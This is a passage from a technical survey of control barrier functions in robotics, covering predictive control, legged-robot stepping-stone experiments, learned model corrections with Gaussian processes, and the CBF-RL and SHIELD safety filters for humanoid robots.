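In the cruise-control simulation, a 1,650-kilogram car starts 100 metres behind another travelling at 16 metres per second. It can brake at a quarter of gravity and has to keep a gap of 1.8 seconds. The original program became infeasible from starting speeds of 30 and 32 metres per second, while the optimal-decay version kept the gap from both when p_ω was 10⁸, a very heavy penalty on changing ω. With p_ω = 100, the car starting at 32 metres per second broke the gap rule after about four seconds, though that does not in itself mean a collision. The penalty was probably so light that the program raised ω instead of braking, until braking could no longer preserve the gap. The designer therefore no longer has to tune α for feasibility, but a bad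 p_ω can make the car unsafe.

Zeng, Li and Sreenath (2021), in *Enhancing Feasibility and Safety of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, carried the idea over to predictive control:

h(x_{k+1}) ≥ ω_k(1 − γ)h(x_k), with ω_k ≥ 0.

In this version, a smaller ω loosens the condition. The braking cart can reach 2.62 where the barrier condition requires 2.7, so ω = 0.97 is enough. Because ω can fall to zero, the program has a solution whenever a planner with plain distance constraints does, and γ no longer affects feasibility. Designers can also save computing time by applying the barrier to only the first few steps of the plan.

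They tested it on a triple integrator, whose input is jerk, the rate of change of acceleration. The system started at rest 2 metres from a boundary, accelerating towards it at 1 metre per second squared, with jerk limited to 1 metre per second cubed. With γ = 0.05, only the slack-variable version could start. An earlier remedy from another group, which imposes a single barrier condition at the start of the plan, became infeasible after about five seconds at the larger values of γ.

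Zeng and colleagues say that this resolves the trade-off between safety and feasibility, which seems too strong. If the penalty for moving ω away from 1 is too small, the planner behaves more like one with a distance constraint and reacts late, as they warn. The trade-off has moved from the choice of γ to the choice of this penalty. The new version is better because a poor choice now usually gives a less cautious plan instead of no plan. The guarantee also covers only the planned steps where the barrier constraint is imposed. They hypothesised that replanning would keep the actual path safe and left the proof for later.

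### ANYmal on stepping stones

In *Multi-Layered Safety for Legged Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2020), Grandia, Taylor and colleagues combined barriers with predictive control on ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Two of them worked at ETH Zurich and two, including Ames, at Caltech. They studied the same stepping-stone problem as Nguyen and suggested that his barrier controllers had not been used on hardware because their look-ahead was too short.

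Their controller has two layers. A planner running 30 times a second computes contact forces and joint velocities using a simplified model of the robot. A tracking controller running 400 times a second turns the plan into motor torques using the full dynamics. Because the planner sets velocities, it can enforce the first stage of the exponential CBF, ḣ + γh ≥ 0, directly, while the tracking controller enforces the second stage through the torques. Their safe region, which replaces Nguyen's circles, is an area around the target stone that shrinks while the foot is in the air and matches the target when the foot lands.

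They simulated five versions on randomly displaced stones, trotting at 0.25 metres per second:

| Foot constraint in the planner | Barrier in the tracking controller | Steps taken | Missteps | Time foot was outside its region (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 28 | 5 | 2.4 |
| Barrier | No | 140 | 6 | 2.3 |
| Position only | No | 140 | 5 | 15.3 |
| Position only | Yes | 140 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Barrier | Yes | 140 | 0 | 0.4 |

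The version in the first row, which is closest to the DURUS controller, soon lost its balance because its corrections were late and forceful. Adding planning fixed most of this problem. The barrier in the tracking controller then removed the remaining missteps, which averaged only 2.5 to 4.3 millimetres in the versions that finished. Using the barrier in both layers mainly stopped the planner from producing movements that the tracking controller would have to override.

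The physical robot then trotted over stepping stones and a wooden pallet. Grandia and colleagues had mapped the terrain in advance and trimmed 5 centimetres from the edge of each region to allow for errors in the robot's estimated position. The robot rarely violated the barrier conditions. They believed this was the first successful experiment with CBFs on a legged robot. If so, the 2017 biped navigation was only simulated.

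Grandia and colleagues borrowed the exponential CBF directly. They took less from MPC-CBF, since they built on their own earlier predictive controller and kept the barrier in continuous time. They cite MPC-CBF as an existing combination of predictive control and barrier functions, and note that it had neither two layers nor an experiment. Because of Ames's old ties to Sreenath, their work is also weaker evidence of independent uptake than the Zurich affiliation suggests.

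### Faster planning, public code and later users

Computing time was still a problem, especially for long plans. To reduce it, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Iterative Convex Optimization for Model Predictive Control*, combined Belta's work on high-order CBFs with the Berkeley group's predictive controller and its slack variables. They used a discrete-time high-order condition that others had already defined.

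Their method starts from a rough plan. For each planned position, it finds the nearest point on the obstacle, draws the tangent there and constrains the robot to the side of that line away from the obstacle. It also replaces the dynamics with a linear approximation around the plan. These changes make the problem convex and quick to solve, and its solution becomes the next rough plan. The loop repeats until the plan stops changing much. A drawback is that each tangent rules out some safe space.

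Liu and colleagues compared their iterative method with the nonlinear version on a unicycle model from 1,000 random states. For 24-step plans with γ = 0.4 and the full second-order condition, the nonlinear program took 29.9 seconds on average and the iterative one 0.135 seconds. The iterative program was about 200 times faster, but it still took longer than the model's time step of 0.1 seconds, so this MATLAB version could not have controlled a real vehicle at that rate. The nonlinear program failed from 14.4% of the states, against 10.2% for the iterative one. For four-step plans, the iterative method failed slightly more often, at 6.3% against 5.8%. Liu and colleagues attributed its advantage on long plans largely to looser stopping rules.

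A second extension from Berkeley, *Safety-Critical Control and Planning for Obstacle Avoidance between Polytopes* by Thirugnanam, Zeng and Sreenath, models robots and obstacles as bodies with flat sides and corners. This matters in a tight corridor where a circle around the robot would not fit. With such shapes, planners that used distance constraints needed long plans and could only run offline. The paper uses the barrier condition to shorten the plan.

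The group has published much of its code. Ecosyste.ms' *NMPC-DCLF-DCBF*, a catalogue entry for the group's main collection, links to MATLAB code for MPC-CBF, the slack-variable version and the iterative method, under the permissive MIT licence. By April 2025 the collection had 256 stars, which are roughly bookmarks, and 46 forks, which are copies other people made to work on. The original MPC-CBF repository had another 137 stars and 38 forks, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub topics*. These numbers are respectable for control theory, but they don't measure how many people ran the code on a robot.

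Peng, Paredes and colleagues at Ohio State University returned to the problem of the 2017 paper in *Real-Time Safe Bipedal Robot Navigation using Linear Discrete Control Barrier Functions* (2024). They made the discrete barrier constraint linear so that a planner could run in real time, and tested it in simulation on the humanoid Digit. One of them, Ayonga Hereid, had co-written the DURUS paper with Nguyen and Sreenath, so this is another case involving a past collaborator.

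More recent work elsewhere has the same structure as MPC-CBF. Gunarso, Tamba and Chandra (2026), at Parahyangan Catholic University in Indonesia, designed a stabilising predictive controller for a two-wheeled robot, then added a barrier constraint for fixed and moving obstacles. *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025) addresses the nonconvexity that Agrawal and Sreenath encountered. It uses barriers whose value is a matrix instead of a single number and finds a safe input by solving two convex problems in sequence. In its experiments, this method was considerably faster and more reliable than nonconvex optimisation.

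*Velocity Obstacle-Based Control Barrier Function for Safety-Critical Predictive Control* (Trotti and Meli, University of Verona, 2026) changes the barrier function h so that it depends on whether the robot's current velocity puts it on course for a collision, as well as on its position. For a robot driven by forces, this lowers the relative degree from two to one and avoids the conflicts with motor limits that high-order barriers can cause. Trotti and Meli enforce the exact discrete-time condition only on the first step of the plan and use linear approximations for the rest.

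## Barrier functions combined with machine learning

A safety filter is only as reliable as its model of the robot. If a car weighs twice as much as its model specifies, the force that the filter calculates to slow it at 3 metres per second squared will slow it at only 1.5.

If ḣ_model is the rate the model predicts, the true rate is

ḣ = ḣ_model(x, u) + Δ(x, u),

where Δ is the model's error. Δ is a single number for each state and input, so it is easier to learn than the robot's full dynamics. It also has the form a(x) + b(x)u, so a corrected barrier condition can stay linear in the input. Jason Choi and Fernando Castañeda, working with Sreenath and Tomlin, tried two ways of estimating it.

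### A correction learned by trial and error

Choi, Castañeda and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, trained a neural network to supply a and b for the five constraints that depend on the dynamics: two exponential CBFs for foot position, a CLF for stability and two limits on contact forces. They used reinforcement learning (RL), which usually rewards a robot for doing a task, but mainly rewarded accurate prediction. The training program measured each derivative from the robot's motion and penalised the squared difference from the network's estimate, with an extra penalty for failures such as falling. The quadratic program then used the corrected constraints.

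They tested this on RABBIT, a simulated two-legged robot with five links that moves in a vertical plane. Its true mass and inertia were double the model's. The stones required steps of about 35 centimetres, varying at random, with a tolerance of 5 centimetres. Training took 133 episodes of ten steps each, or about 75 minutes on a desktop processor. The robot then landed on all 20 stones in the test without exceeding the friction limit. With the uncorrected model, it averaged 5.6 steps before missing a stone.

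The network also worked with a type of error absent from its training, a weight added to the torso of a robot whose mass otherwise matched the model. The robot stayed on the stones with loads from 43 to 72 kilograms, more than its own 32. There was a lower limit presumably because the network had learned to correct for a heavy robot and overcorrected when the load was light.

Training works only if the uncorrected controller runs long enough to produce useful data. The method succeeded when the robot's true mass was 0.7 times the modelled mass. At half the modelled mass, the uncorrected controller failed after 0.06 seconds, which was too soon for training to work. The method also gives no bound on the network's error, so the corrected filter has no formal guarantee.

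Ames's group tested a related idea on hardware. In *Episodic Learning for Safe Bipedal Locomotion with Control Barrier Functions*, Csomay-Shanklin, Cosner and colleagues (2021) used learning to reduce model error on the same stepping-stone problem. They describe their work as the first experimental demonstration of CBFs on a bipedal robot.

### An estimate with error bars

A Gaussian process is a statistical method that predicts a function from samples and attaches a standard deviation σ to each prediction. Near existing data σ is small, and far from it σ is large. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, used one to predict Δ, with mean μ, and required the barrier condition to hold for a pessimistic estimate:

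ḣ_model + μ − βσ ≥ −αh.

The constant β sets the width of the error bars. The mean μ is linear in the input u, but σ is the length of a vector that depends on u, so the constraint is no longer linear. The filter becomes a second-order cone program, which is still convex and quick to solve. In simulation, solving it took about 7 milliseconds per step on a laptop.

This program may have no solution even without motor limits. For example, a steady wind might push a cart towards a wall, while each unit of motor command moves it away at 1 metre per second, as estimated from data. If the margin of error is 0.3, each extra unit adds at least 0.7 metres per second, so a large enough command is sure to satisfy the condition. If the margin is 1.2, the motor might push the cart towards the wall. A larger command eventually makes the worst-case estimate worse, so there may be no command that satisfies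 the condition.

For a single input, let w be the predicted effect of one unit of u on ḣ, and s the amount each unit adds to σ when u is large. If |w| > βs, a solution always exists. If |w| < βs, the pessimistic margin peaks at some finite input, and a solution exists only if that peak is at least zero. With several inputs, the first case becomes a test for a negative eigenvalue, which checks whether some direction of input improves safety faster than it adds uncertainty. If one does, the program is feasible. Castañeda and colleagues also worked out the remaining cases, so their conditions are both necessary and sufficient.

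With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error lies within βσ of the prediction for all states and inputs at once, so the true barrier condition holds with at least that probability whenever the program has a solution. This guarantee assumes that h is a valid CBF for the real robot, that measurement noise is bounded and that Δ is smooth to a known degree. As with the optimal-decay CBF, the feasibility result is only point-wise. Choi's *Publications* page lists a later paper by the same group on recursive feasibility, the property that the program stays solvable from one step to the next.

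They tested the new filter on simulated adaptive cruise control, with a car twice as heavy as its model. With the uncorrected filter, the car broke the gap rule after about seven seconds. The new filter learned over seven runs from only 189 data points. The early runs ended when the optimization program became infeasible, which always happened before the car became unsafe. A real car would still need a way to choose its next action at that point.

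### Choosing which data to use

The usual difficulty with Gaussian processes is computing time. Calculating σ from N data points takes time proportional to N² at every control step, and complicated robots need thousands of points. In *Constraint-Guided Online Data Selection for Scalable Data-Driven Safety Filters* (2023, published in a journal in 2025), Choi, Castañeda and colleagues select a new set of a few dozen points at each step.

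Their selection rule follows from the feasibility analysis. Uncertainty matters most in the input direction that, according to the data, raises h fastest. The algorithm ranks the points by how much they reveal about that direction near the current state. Taking the top 30 tends to produce near-copies, such as successive instants of one run, so after each pick the algorithm discards any points too closely correlated with it. The time needed now grows in proportion to N. As an added fallback when the problem is infeasible, the filter applies the input, within the motor's limits, that comes closest to satisfying the constraint.

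On a simulated RABBIT with doubled mass, selecting 30 of 12,765 data points cut the average computing time from 238 milliseconds to 23, just within the 25 available. That filter used a CLF to enforce stability, while the safety test used a real cart on a rail, which had to swing a pole upright while staying within 35 centimetres of the centre. When the filter used the manufacturer's model, the cart exceeded the limit in several trials. With all 6,957 data points, the program took 60 milliseconds and the delay spoiled the swing-up. With 40 selected points, it took 12 milliseconds and the cart stayed within the limit in all ten runs.

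The controller balanced the pole within 20 seconds in only six of the ten runs. Near the end of the rail, the filter let the pole drop to keep the cart inside the limit, as intended. Ten runs without a violation are encouraging, but they cannot rule out a failure rate as high as one in four. The error bars also depended partly on tuning, because Choi and colleagues chose β by checking it against the training data.

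They used the exponential method to build the barrier from h = 0.35² − s², where s is the cart's position. Like the barrier for the track with two walls, it has a flat spot in the middle, at s = 0. Ong and colleagues later criticised this flat spot, but it caused no violation in the ten runs.

### Planning around a learned walking policy

All these methods start from equations for the robot and correct them. Li, Zeng, Thirugnanam and Sreenath instead built a model from recorded data in *Bridging Model-based Safety and Model-free Reinforcement Learning through System Identification* (2022). They first used RL to train a policy that makes Cassie, a life-size bipedal robot, walk. Then they treated the robot and its policy as one system, recorded commands and the resulting motion, such as forward walking speed, and fitted a low-dimensional linear model to those records. A planner can use that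 model without any information about Cassie's joints.

Suppose the fitted model predicts that the robot closes half the gap between its actual and commanded speed every 0.4 seconds. A planner can then work out how early to command a stop before a wall, much as it would for the cart. The learned policy handles balance and foot placement.

This only makes sense if the walking robot behaves like a stable system. In support, the paper describes Cassie almost falling and then recovering, as the policy kept its motion under control. That observation covers only one policy, and a safety proof on the linear model still does not cover cases where Cassie departs from that model. The team examined two policies, one with a memory of four time steps and one that also encoded the last two seconds of movement.

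Li and Bike Zhang went on to work mostly on the learned policies themselves, which apparently carry no formal safety guarantee. Training makes falls rarer in the simulated conditions but does not prove that the robot stays in any safe set. *SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) cites three controllers from Sreenath's group among learned controllers whose "black-box" nature makes formal guarantees hard to give: GenLoco for four-legged robots, the Berkeley Humanoid, and a humanoid walking controller from a 2024 paper that Zhang co-wrote.

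### Training with a filter, then removing it

Lizhi Yang, joint first author of *SHIELD* (2025), was an undergraduate in Sreenath's group. Its companion paper, *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025), tries to put the barrier into the learned policy itself. *CBF-RL* criticizes RL research on humanoids for focusing mostly on performance and expressive movement, and its examples include work by Li and by Zhang with Sreenath.

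Yang, Blake Werner, Massimiliano de Sa and Ames were all at Caltech when they wrote *CBF-RL*. They cite Agrawal and Sreenath's 2017 paper for the discrete-time condition, but not the 2020 RL paper by Choi and Castañeda. For filtering a policy's actions, they cite Cheng, Orosz, Murray and Burdick, who combined barrier functions, RL and a learned model of uncertainty in 2019, before the Berkeley work.

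During training, the policy outputs a velocity v for a simplified model of the robot, a point that moves exactly as commanded. A safety filter corrects any velocity that violates the barrier condition ∇h·v ≥ −αh. With a single linear constraint, the filter can calculate the correction from a simple formula instead of running an optimisation, which saves computation when 4,096 simulated robots are training at once.

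The policy also receives a barrier reward,

r = min(∇h·v + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1,

where v_safe is the filtered velocity and σ is now just a scale. The first term measures how far the proposal breaks the condition, and the rest is a penalty of up to 1 that grows with the size of the correction. Take a cart 1 metre from a wall with α = 1 and σ = 0.5. The condition permits 1 metre per second. If the policy proposes 3, the filter cuts it to 1 and the reward is about −3. A proposal of 1.1 costs only 0.14, and a permitted speed costs nothing.

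The simulator moves in steps, while the filter uses the continuous-time condition. Yang and colleagues proved that the mismatch is small for the simplified model. If a controller meets the continuous condition and the system stays in a bounded region, then after k steps of length Δt

h(q_k) ≥ (1 − αΔt)^k h(q_0) − μ(Δt)/(αΔt).

The first part is the 2017 discrete-time bound with γ = αΔt. The second is the error added by using the continuous condition, where μ is the largest one-step error from treating h as a straight line. On the track with two walls, with h = 100 − x², α = 1 and speeds up to 2 metres per second, the cart could go about 2 centimetres past a wall with steps of 0.1 seconds, or 2 millimetres with steps of 0.01 seconds.

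The theorem requires a smooth barrier function h, but the one used in the navigation test has kinks where the nearest obstacle changes. More importantly, the theorem applies only to controllers that always meet the barrier condition, and a trained policy running without its filter may not meet it.

The evidence for removing the filter is therefore experimental. Yang and colleagues trained policies to steer a point around random obstacles to a goal and tested each in 1,000 new layouts:

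| Used in training | Filter at deployment | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | Yes | 99.0% |
| Filter and barrier reward | No | 92.7% |
| Barrier reward only | No | 91.9% |
| Filter only | Yes | 98.8% |
| Filter only | No | 38.7% |
| Neither | No | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, a policy trained with only the filter did worse than one trained without it, probably because it had learned to rely on the filter's corrections. Adding the reward mostly fixed this. But the reward alone did almost as well, and a gap of 0.8 percentage points over 1,000 layouts could easily be chance. The combination had a clearer advantage when random disturbances affected the motion (91.7% against 87.6%). Filtering also prevented safety violations during training and sped up learning. Removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1% to about 7%, so the policy had only partly internalised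 safety, although Yang and colleagues describe it as having done so.

They then trained walking policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot and ran them on the real machine without further training. The policy set the positions of 12 leg joints 50 times a second. In the first task, the robot located obstacles with a camera and changed its velocity to avoid them, even when the operator's command would have led to a collision. In the second, it climbed stairs without seeing them, relying on its sense of its own joints and body. For this task, they defined h as the distance between the swinging foot and the next riser, to keep the robot from catching its toe.

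The G1 climbed wooden stairs with 14-centimetre risers and outdoor concrete stairs with 14- and 15-centimetre risers. On 30-centimetre risers, the policy trained with the barrier went up and down, while the one trained without it clipped a riser and stumbled. This is impressive for a robot about 1.3 metres tall, but it is less clear how much the barrier contributed, because the stair training also rewarded foot clearance according to the height of the stair ahead and penalised force on the swinging foot. The hardware tests show that the method can work on a real humanoid, but the paper reports no success rates for them.

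### Keeping the filter

*SHIELD* leaves the learned walking policy alone and filters the velocity commands sent to it. The filter treats the robot as a point that follows each command with a random error. A generative model learns the distribution of that error from about six minutes of real walking, and the filter applies the discrete-time condition on average:

E[h(x_{k+1})] ≥ (1 − γ)h(x_k).

This gives a bound on the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps. If σ² now bounds the variance of h at each step and δ the amount by which h can fall short of its expected value, the probability is at most

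e^(a/δ) (σ²K/λ)^(λ/δ²), with a = (1 − γ)^K h(x₀) and λ = aδ + σ²K.

With σ = 0.1, δ = 0.5, γ = 0.01 and K = 10, the bound is 14% for a robot that starts at h = 1 and 0.35% for one that starts at h = 2. In practice the designer picks an acceptable risk and the program solves for γ, so the robot becomes more cautious when its movements are less predictable.

The bound is only as reliable as the estimates of σ and δ, which Yang and colleagues derive from recorded data and the length of the robot's steps. Their proof covers only one obstacle. For longer runs, they add up the risks of successive intervals. In their simulation, an interval was ten steps of 0.01 seconds each, so a permitted risk of 1% per interval would add up to 100% after ten seconds. The simulated violation rates were well below the targets, which suggests the bound is very conservative.

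On a G1 humanoid, an ordinary discrete-time filter either hit the obstacle or took almost twice as long to reach the goal. *SHIELD* guided the robot past the obstacle without contact, and it worked with both the manufacturer's walking controller and a custom one. It also avoided pedestrians outdoors.

*SHIELD* can offer a probabilistic guarantee under assumptions that must be checked, and a user can add a new constraint without retraining the policy. *CBF-RL* offers no formal guarantee once the filter is removed, but the robot then does not have to run a filter that could make errors when position estimates are noisy. The two methods are compatible, and the best result in the navigation table came from using the filter in both training and deployment.

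In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) argue that one-step barrier conditions are short-sighted for walking robots, because a scuffed foot may cause a fall only several steps later. They train a group of neural networks to predict whether the robot will stay up over a longer horizon, and use a cautious average of the predictions in place of h. As in *CBF-RL*, they filter actions during training and penalise the policy for needing correction, but they keep the filter after training.

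In simulations of a four-legged Unitree Go2 with noisy actions and sudden pushes, their method succeeded more often than standard RL alone or standard RL with a learned one-step barrier. Looking half a second ahead worked best. A full second made the filter too cautious and harder to train. They did not test *CBF-RL*, and their filter has no hard guarantee either, since it relaxes its constraint when the networks disagree.

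In principle, a robot that meets a valid CBF's condition at every instant stays safe indefinitely. The objection that CBFs are short-sighted applies when h leaves out whatever causes the failure. Distance to an obstacle is a reasonable h for a point that moves as commanded, but it doesn't measure whether a humanoid is losing its balance.
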